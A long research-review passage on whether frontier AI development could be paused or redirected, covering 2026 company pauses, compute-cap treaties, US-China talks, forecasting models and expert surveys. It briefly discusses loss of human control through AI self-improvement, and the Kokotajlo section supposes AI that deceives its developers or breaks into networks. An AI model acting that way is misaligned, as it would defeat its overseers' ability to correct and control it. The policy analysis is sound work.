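None of the 2026 pauses went far down this table. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By his reckoning, a leader that stopped alone for six months would lose its lead. The developers' willingness to stop for 11 days or six weeks is therefore very weak evidence of what they would do if stopping meant falling behind.

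The gap would be smaller if the developer kept doing research, as OpenAI and Anthropic did during their partial pauses. A joint halt would avoid the gap, but nobody tested one in 2026. The pauses also concerned problems engineers could fix, such as an open internet connection, so each developer could expect to resume fairly soon. If researchers found they had no reliable way to control a more capable model, nobody would know when training could resume, and the pressure to lower the standard would keep growing.

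Although outside investigators examined the Hugging Face attack, most of what is known about the pauses comes from the companies, which chose what to announce and had an interest in looking careful. A developer that considered a pause and decided against it would have had no reason to say so. The public cases therefore cannot show how often developers stop when they should.

Anthropic is due to start its delayed training run in January 2027. Amodei has said he could postpone it again if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety. A further delay of several months while Google and OpenAI kept releasing better models would be much harder to dismiss as routine maintenance.

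## Feasibility studies: could development still be halted or redirected?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in 2026 and when to start again. A halt lasting years would need governments to agree with one another and impose it. Governments could be too late if AI improves faster than they can respond, if society becomes too dependent on AI systems to switch them off, or if the means of building superintelligence spread too widely for anyone to control.

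### Slow laws and fast models

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until August 2026. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, it grew 64-fold in those two years.

That figure depends heavily on the doubling time. Doubling every seven months gives an 11-fold increase, while doubling every 89 days gives a nearly 300-fold increase. The estimates also come mostly from software tasks. Being able to complete tasks 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous, nor does it mean a regulator needs 64 times as many staff to check whether the developer tested it properly.

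The two years are also a poor measure of how fast a government can act. European lawmakers chose the delay to give companies and officials time to prepare, and developers had to follow the rules from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them. Governments can move much faster when they already have the legal power. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on AI chip exports, and the limits took effect three days later, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

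Suppose a frightening incident happens when models can do tasks of a certain length, and real danger begins when they can do tasks eight times as long. If task length doubles every four months, governments would have a year to respond. A new law that took two years to pass would come a year too late, but regulators could issue an order under an existing law within a week. Lawmakers can therefore avoid much of the delay by giving regulators emergency powers in advance, the kind of flexibility Collingridge recommended. The powers would not help if officials were unwilling to use them.

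Slow regulation can also speed up the adoption of AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that employers have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes when they hire people, but few such rules apply when they use AI. A company that finds people and AI equally good at a job may therefore choose AI.

### Systems that nobody can afford to switch off

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, so they have had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

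AI that did most jobs better and more cheaply than people would weaken these reasons. Companies would replace workers because their competitors were doing so. Households would have less to spend, and businesses would respond less to what households wanted. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and those companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. The economy might grow quickly throughout, so the usual statistics would show little sign of these changes.

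Going back would also become harder, because people would stop learning skills they expected AI to take over. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read all its scans. In the first year, its radiologists could take over again the same day. Twenty years later, if nobody had trained in radiology since, the hospital would need a decade or more to train replacements. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar point in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, comparing such AI systems to oil companies and the internet, which nobody can simply turn off.

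*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) argues that even company owners might not be safe in an economy with superintelligent machines and hardly any regulation. Companies that keep more of their earnings grow faster, so competition favours those that pay less to workers, governments and shareholders. For example, suppose two companies of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays half of its earnings to its owners and grows by 5% a year, while the other has no human owners and grows by 10%. After 30 years, the second is four times as large as the first. Pueyo finds some hope in this, because rich people who saw the danger would have their own reason to support a change of course. But he deliberately leaves out political resistance, so his thought experiment shows only what competition might do if nobody interfered.

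In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the loss of human influence could reinforce itself but leave out the ways people might push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand limits on AI. The workers who now fear for their jobs are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a single worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

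He thinks the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause a social upheaval, which could stop anyone from building it. But he concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that people whose jobs depended on AI might defend it, and that governments might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger. Society could also follow the gradual path for years before any revolt began.

Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, and the American elections of November 2026 support his view. Their success would depend a good deal on timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so workers lose this power as AI replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore accept that people will resist and still worry that the resistance will come too late.

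However, their argument is mainly about how hard it is to *remove* AI systems. A government could ban the training of more capable models and let hospitals keep the ones they already use. Dependence on today's AI would make such a ban harder only if people also depended on constant improvement, or if the companies that ran the systems could block the law.

### What a treaty would require

Most proposals for a halt start with advanced chips, which are much easier to control than software, which is easy to copy, or researchers, who can move abroad. The chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and developers need thousands of them to train a leading model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out an early draft treaty that borrowed from those on nuclear and chemical weapons.

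Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of calculations a developer can use to train a model. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

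If each chip does about 10^15 useful calculations a second, the limits work out like this:

| Calculations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |

A site with 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 calculations in about 28 hours, which is why the coalition would watch large sites closely. The limit is low by recent standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for a model it released for anyone to download. The treaty would therefore stop companies from training new models comparable to many already in use, though customers could keep using the existing ones.

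Governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports, surprise inspections and tips from employees to find the chips. Inspectors would have constant access to large sites at first. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips might show whether someone was training a new model or running an existing one. The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

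Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the delay might last a couple of years. A worldwide halt could last for decades. They accept that the treaty would hurt financial markets and mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and that it could expose secrets and enable authoritarian abuse.

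The plan's designers believe it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but no government has tried inspections like these. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The plan is therefore better evidence that a halt is technically possible than that one is likely.

### Aguirre's plan to build tools instead

Governments could also redirect AI development without halting all of it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He proposes preventing developers from combining all three. They could still build a drug-design program far better than any chemist, provided it did nothing else, or an assistant that answered questions on every subject, provided a person approved its actions. He calls such systems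 Tool AI and thinks they could provide most of the benefits people hope to get from AGI.

Governments would limit the computing power used both to train a system and to run it, since a system works more slowly with less of it. Security features in the chips, like those in phones, would help enforce the limits. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had been careful, while developers of more limited systems would get some legal protection.

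Companies would lose less money under this plan than under a complete halt because they could use their data centres to build and run tools. They might therefore resist it less.

But the line between a tool and an AGI is hard to enforce. Developers can turn a general model into an autonomous agent by giving it access to other software and letting it work without approval. Many developers already sell such agents, so Aguirre's rule would now affect popular products that were less common when he proposed it. Customers would also be tempted to skip human approval because it slows work down. His limits on computing power would probably be easier to enforce than his rule about autonomy.

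### Cheaper methods, spare chips and secret projects

A fixed limit on computing power weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose the limit is 10^24 calculations, a dangerous model needs 10^26 today, and researchers cut that number by two-thirds every year. In a little over four years, a developer could train the model within the limit. After about eight years, 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week.

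Scher and colleagues reply that the coalition could lower the limit, though it would then have to monitor many more small groups of chips. They add that it could also restrict research that reduces the computation needed for training. If that computation then fell by only a third each year, the model would take more than 11 years to come within the limit of 10^24. However, inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than data centres, because a few people can do it without a large building. A limit on chips could therefore delay development considerably, but probably not halt it permanently.

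Some critics worry that chips would pile up during a pause. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year during a three-year pause, developers would have eight times as many at the end. A training run that used to take eight months could then take one, so AI might advance more suddenly than it would have without the pause. But companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, and older chips would wear out. Governments could also raise the limit on training slowly at the end. The possibility of a sudden advance is therefore a better reason to plan the end of a pause carefully than to avoid starting one.

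The most serious of these objections is that countries could cheat. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The treaty had no provision for inspections. Nuclear inspectors caught North Korea misreporting its plutonium in the early 1990s, but the country later left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections can make cheating much easier to detect, but stopping it also requires enforcement.

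A secret AI project would need a lot of chips and electricity, so the larger and faster it was, the easier it would be to find. A training run of 10^27 calculations would take about three years on 10,000 chips. It would take about four months on 100,000 chips, but the site would use roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Nobody knows whether a run of that size could produce superintelligence.

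Chips already sold may be harder to find than new ones leaving a factory. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for that four-month run. Every year without a tracking system adds more chips that inspectors would have to trace.

Mint reports the argument that even if a pause were possible, it would not last, because the United States and China are each desperately afraid of falling behind. Aguirre replies that winning a race to AGI is worth less than the racers think. The winner would also have to stop everyone else from building it, and a nuclear-armed rival might attack to prevent that. If both governments agreed with him, they would be in the stag hunt described earlier, where a halt can hold if each side trusts the other.

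### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have tried to discuss the dangers of AI before. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally saw American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

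The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Within weeks, American officials were discussing an emergency channel with China. This is evidence that governments sometimes respond to warnings before it is too late, though agreeing to talk required very little of them.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. At their September summit in Washington, they set up what the White House called the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title does not mean they discussed limits on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Trump said at the time that the United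 States led in AI by at least a year and that he did not want to open its work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

An incident channel could still be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that governments might use it when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. They would first need laws requiring their companies to report such incidents, and then a shared rule about which ones to pass on. Using the channel would give each country some experience of exchanging sensitive information, which they would also have to do under a treaty. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

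Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither country accepted any limit on training. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

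That condition is some of the clearest evidence that investment makes a halt harder. The more money investors put into AI companies, the more value a strict rule could destroy, and the president has given that loss as a reason to reject such a rule. The condition suggests that he would need much stronger evidence of danger than he has seen so far, though it does not prove that he would accept the loss of millions of lives to protect share prices.

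The new American limits on chip exports took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. They require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese firms had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. American companies are exempt. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it wanted to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind.

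Export limits slow China down for now, but they also give it a strong reason to develop a separate chip industry. If it succeeded, the United States and its allies could no longer control the world's chip supply alone. China's factories would still be few and large enough to inspect, but inspectors would need China's permission. Export limits could therefore help the United States in a race while making the race harder to end.

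### Wang's warning about the "default path"

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". He expected AI to automate AI research soon, and found it hard to imagine people keeping control if it then improved itself without limits. He also criticised the "lazy" belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that developers only need to make it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wrote that avoiding a "handover" of society to AI would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

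Wang's confidence came partly from a mathematical proof. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Wang argued that AI research is much less demanding than such a proof, so AI should be able to do it. The proof is strong evidence of reasoning ability, but weaker evidence that AI can run a laboratory. Research also requires scientific judgement, and AI agents did badly at this in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

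Wang rejects inevitability even though his job is to build superintelligence. However, according to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should make it slow down. Fithian favors an immediate halt to training new frontier models and negotiations with China to make the halt international. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected Wang's premise. She sees no risk of superintelligence and worries more about what powerful people will do with AI.

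Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Wang. In September, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new government department to oversee the technology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" to act. An American ban could strengthen the country's position in talks with China by showing that the United States was willing to bear some of the burden.

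Wang defended Meta the next day, writing that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He added that Mark Zuckerberg had called for every laboratory to use the vast majority of its computing power to serve customers rather than for AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg's proposal would be a change of direction, and auditors could check it more easily than a promise to be thoughtful. It would also be expensive for some developers. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so it would have to nearly double that share to reach even half.

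## Forecasting models that treat investment as an input

A limit on computing power slows AI only to the extent that progress depends on computing power. Forecasting models quantify that dependence. They take spending over time as an input and estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, so they bear on both whether revenue from AI can fund the next stage of its development and how much progress that money would produce. Their dates differ by more than a decade, largely because of different assumptions about how long spending can keep growing.

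### From dollars to dates

Most of these forecasting models describe a loop. A developer buys computing power and uses it, along with better algorithms, to train a more capable AI system. That system earns revenue and does some of the research that used to need people. The developer spends the revenue on more computing power and uses it, along with the better algorithms the research produces, to train the next system.

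Whether the loop pays for itself depends on how fast revenue grows compared with costs. If each new model costs three times as much as the last, and a $10 billion model earns $30 billion, the developer can pay for the next model from its own income. If that model earns $90 billion, it covers the one after it too. If it earns only $40 billion, outside investors have to supply the other $50 billion, which they will do only if they expect a later model to repay them.

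To predict AI systems' abilities from spending, forecasters usually estimate "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a tenth of the calculations, each of its calculations counts as ten.

### Davidson's compute-centred model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, wrote the effective compute in the largest training run as

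effective compute = algorithm quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient in a year, chips do 40% more calculations per dollar, and spending triples, effective compute grows 8.4-fold. With flat spending, it would still grow 2.8-fold.

Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to readily automating all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year. He guessed that automating all the tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

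He first estimated how quickly people could cross that gap by spending money, with no help from AI. Effective compute would grow about fivefold a year to begin with. Growth would then fall to about 2.5-fold, because developers would already be using as large a share of the world's AI chips as they could. Adding AI's own contribution to research and to the economy shortened the time a good deal:

| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
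|---|---|
| Simple estimate, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automating research and other work | 5 |
| Median when the uncertain assumptions vary | 3 |

The transition took less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth. The median date for AGI, which Davidson defined as AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, was 2043. An older method with the same assumptions about how much computing AGI needs had given 2053. The new date was earlier partly because Davidson allowed for more spending on the largest training run.

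He also guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. The step from AGI to superintelligence matters most for the claim about superintelligence, but it was not his main focus.

The model assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, the model's dates are of little use as forecasts. The model also leaves out data shortages and the delay between building a system and putting it to use.

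The blog Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's result to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is too steep to ski. Progress can likewise be continuous but too fast for a government that needs two years to pass a law.

### GATE and the world economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, extends the loop to the whole world economy. In the model, part of the world's output goes into chips and research, AI takes over more tasks, output grows, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

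Research has diminishing returns in *GATE*. For algorithms, the growth rate is

growth rate = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is the present quality of the algorithms, I is research spending, and the other symbols are constants. With φ at 1 and λ at 0.5, for example, algorithms that are twice as good improve at half the rate for the same money, and spending has to quadruple to restore the old rate. Chip design follows an equation of the same form. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better chip designs help only with new purchases, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

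Buying chips in a hurry also costs more, because factories take time to build. With one simple choice of constants, doubling the world's stock of computing power at once raises the price per chip to 2.3 times the ordinary price, and tripling it raises the price to 4.3 times.

The model then uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI automates. That share stays at today's level until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase until AI can do every task. If AI automates 10% of tasks today and full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points.

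Epoch AI reports that, in its forecasting model, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out. Economic growth would rise to between 2 and 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year. Most of the investment would come before AI had produced much, because the expected gains are so large.

These results are hard to reconcile with how much investors actually spend. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's recommended AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, more than 60 times what the largest technology companies spent on all their buildings and equipment that year. They call its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. When they changed the model so that developers capture only part of the value of their research and investors face a 50% chance that AI can never automate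 more than 30% of tasks, the recommended investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, though they admit that they cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than the optimum in the GATE model. This gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model as to think that investment is too low. Investors who see obstacles that GATE omits, such as the cost of robots or the risk of heavy taxes, would sensibly spend much less than the model's optimum.

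GATE also doesn't cover superintelligence. Its measure of automation stops at 100% of the tasks people do now, so an AI far beyond human ability scores no higher than one that only matches people at every task. Because the model assumes that enough computing power can automate any task, it provides no evidence that a path to full automation exists, though it can show how investment might pay for such a path if there is one.

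### When spending can no longer multiply

The four largest technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 77% more than the year before. If it kept growing at 77%, it would reach $5.5 trillion in about three and a half years:

| Year | Spending | Share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.1% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.9% |
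| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 3.4% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 5.9% |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so $5.5 trillion is about 4.6% of it. After about nine years, the four companies would be spending as much as the whole world now produces. Growth at this rate therefore has to end, probably long before then, because the companies would use up the profits from their older businesses and lenders would want evidence that they would be repaid.

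AI's own earnings could let investment keep growing for longer. If all the money bought equipment that lasted five years, the equipment in use when spending reached $5.5 trillion would have to earn about $2.4 trillion a year, after running costs, to cover its purchase price. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of roughly $140 billion a year, before costs, in the autumn of 2026. The comparison is rough because some of the spending goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and other companies also sell AI. But Potlogea and Ho estimate that the world's workers are paid about $50 trillion a year. AI could earn the $2.4 trillion if it did a twentieth of that work and its owners kept most of the value. Whether investment can keep growing depends on how soon AI can do that much paid work.

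The philosopher Toby Ord and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, think that AI progress will slow unless AI becomes useful enough in time to help sustain it. Todd argued in 2025 that developers could keep increasing computing power and research staff at the current pace until some time between 2028 and 2032, when progress would slow considerably without AI's help. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about his writing on AI and computing.

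On a podcast about AI in 2040, a speaker from Epoch AI described scaling of about five times a year and also expected it to slow within two years. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports estimates of investment by the five largest data-centre companies: about $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. Annual growth would therefore fall from 99% in 2026 to 44% in 2027.

A slowdown in spending would not stop progress. In the earlier example, effective compute still grew 2.8-fold a year with flat spending, although it took nearly nine years to grow 10,000-fold instead of a little over four. The extra years could be very valuable to governments that need time to respond, but they could also be bad for investors. A company that bought chips because it expected revenue to multiply would have bought too many, and the slowdown could turn into a crash.

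Ord and Todd's arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show what AI will be able to do when the slowdown comes. If AI can already do most AI research by 2029, flat spending in 2030 will matter much less. Their view therefore differs from forecasts of rapid progress mainly on whether the slowdown comes before AI can do most AI research.

### Forecasting from revenue

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks that automation may well come first. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when several milestones will arrive, including an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

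In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on revenue. It found that the leading developer's annual revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. A forecaster guesses how much that developer will be earning when the automated coder arrives, then works out the index score that goes with it:

points still needed = 15 × log₁₀(future revenue / present revenue)

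With present revenue of $70 billion and a guess of $1 trillion, the formula gives about 17 points, which would take 14 months at the recent pace of 15 points a year. A guess of $5 trillion gives about 28 points and 22 months. Multiplying the guess by five delays the forecast by only eight months, so the method seems reassuringly insensitive to the guess.

But the method is insensitive only because it assumes that revenue will keep growing tenfold a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow, and use central estimates of five- to sevenfold. At sixfold a year, revenue would take 18 months to reach the $1 trillion guess. If it doubled each year, it would take almost four years. A single company's income of $5 trillion would also equal about 4% of today's world output. The method therefore relies on continued growth, which Ord and Todd doubt.

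Revenue can also overstate or understate progress in AI. One reader points out in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that much of the revenue comes from trial projects and from suppliers that finance their own customers, so it could rise without any improvement in AI. Another reader notes that competition could hold revenue down while AI improved rapidly.

The forecasters prefer a different method, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading developers twice as productive, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as productive. To reach that level, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. He was struck that the methods based on revenue, productivity and METR's time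 horizons gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the main inputs to all three himself.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a great deal. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. In November 2026, the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Shifts of several years within twelve months suggest that any single date deserves little confidence, even though forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes.

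### Whether AI can speed itself up without more money

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding computers and staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

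Each term is a percentage response to a change. From past data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by about 1%, so the first term is 1. They put the last term at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Capabilities Index. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

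Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience using two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. About a year later, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and faster engineers cannot speed up the parts of research that depend on computers.

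At 9%, the three terms multiply to a feedback of about 0.56. AI would then amplify the effect of outside investment without replacing it. In these equations, that much feedback makes algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would from the growth in staff and computers alone. If that growth stopped, progress would gradually slow. With feedback of 0.9, the multiple would be ten instead of 2.3.

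While the feedback is below 1, whoever controls the money and the chips controls the pace of AI progress over the long run, which helps preserve the option of stopping. That control would weaken if the feedback passed 1, though AI would still need computers that somebody could switch off.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If engineers' speed doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the return would have risen from 6% a point to 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

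The calculation also leaves out money that AI earns. In a fuller version of the model, revenue from more capable AI pays for more computers and data, which improve the next model. The loop then sustains itself if the feedback through research and the feedback through revenue add up to more than 1. With 0.56 from research, revenue would have to supply about 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the feedback through revenue yet, so their result doesn't show that the complete loop is too weak to sustain itself.

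They also give reasons why an acceleration might not last. Some algorithms are close to their limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Many algorithms have improved performance mainly in very large training runs, so better ones may be of little use without more computers. The economy might "run out of GDP" to pay for the research. AI could also become extremely good at work with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, without improving much at anything else. That would fall short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

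### Who can change course

None of these models includes an election, a treaty or a board of directors that loses its nerve. They differ in how easily a user can represent one:

| Model | What determines spending | How someone could change course |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | An assumed rate of growth, plus AI's effects on the economy | The user can enter lower growth |
| GATE | A single planner who wants the most valuable consumption over time | Investors can have doubts, in an optional version |
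| AI Futures Project | Forecast growth in computing and revenue | The user can reduce the computing available |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Fixed in the main test, and partly paid for by AI in the fuller version | The paper discusses political barriers, but not in its equations |

GATE comes closest to assuming commitment. Its imaginary planner controls the world's savings, faces no rivals or voters, and ignores the possibility that AI might cause a catastrophe, so its willingness to invest heavily in AI isn't evidence that real societies are committed to AI. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought a planner was a reasonable starting point but limited the model's use for analyzing policy. He wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies on investment.

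The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention. Readers can easily mistake them for predictions of what will happen. The forecasters want governments to intervene, and in July they published a recommended scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Local politics has already affected investment, one of the models' main inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Cancelled projects over three years came to $85 billion. That is about an eighth of what the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, and developers may have moved some projects elsewhere. Still, the cancellations show that people outside the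 industry can reduce investment without an international agreement.

Economic statistics may not show governments when to act. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, an earlier essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo asks whether AI could pass a point of no return before it raises economic growth. AI that could deceive its developers or break into computer networks might be dangerous years before robots and new factories increased output. A government that waited for the growth in GATE's forecasts could then act too late.

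## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Forecasting models calculate how much progress a given amount of spending should produce. AI researchers answer similar questions in surveys. They can account for factors the models omit, but their answers are only educated guesses.

### What half the money would have done

The most direct evidence comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), one of four surveys that this research group has run since 2016. It asked researchers to imagine that one thing had been different over the past decade, and to estimate how much less progress AI would have made. In all, 738 people took part, or 17% of those invited, and each of them saw only some of the questions. The median answers were:

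| What would have been different | Reduction in AI progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half the funding, in universities and companies | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

If AI had progressed 35% more slowly throughout, ten years of progress would have taken a little over 15 years. On this estimate, funding makes AI arrive sooner, but a crash that halved funding for a decade would delay it by only about five years. The five reductions add up to 220%, so they must overlap, as when funding pays for researchers and data.

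Respondents thought cheaper hardware mattered most. AI investors funded only part of the hardware improvement in that decade, since video games also drove GPU development. AI developers are now among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a collapse in AI funding would probably slow chip improvement as well. The 35% figure may therefore understate how much progress depends on investment today.

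*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the question in a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. Hardware costs again had the largest effect. But progress in algorithms, which had tied for second a year earlier, now had one of the two smallest effects, along with researcher effort. A change that large in one year suggests the ranking is unreliable. Unusually many respondents also answered 0% or 100%, which made Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question.

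*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that only about 51% of participants thought unlimited computing power would at least double the rate of progress.

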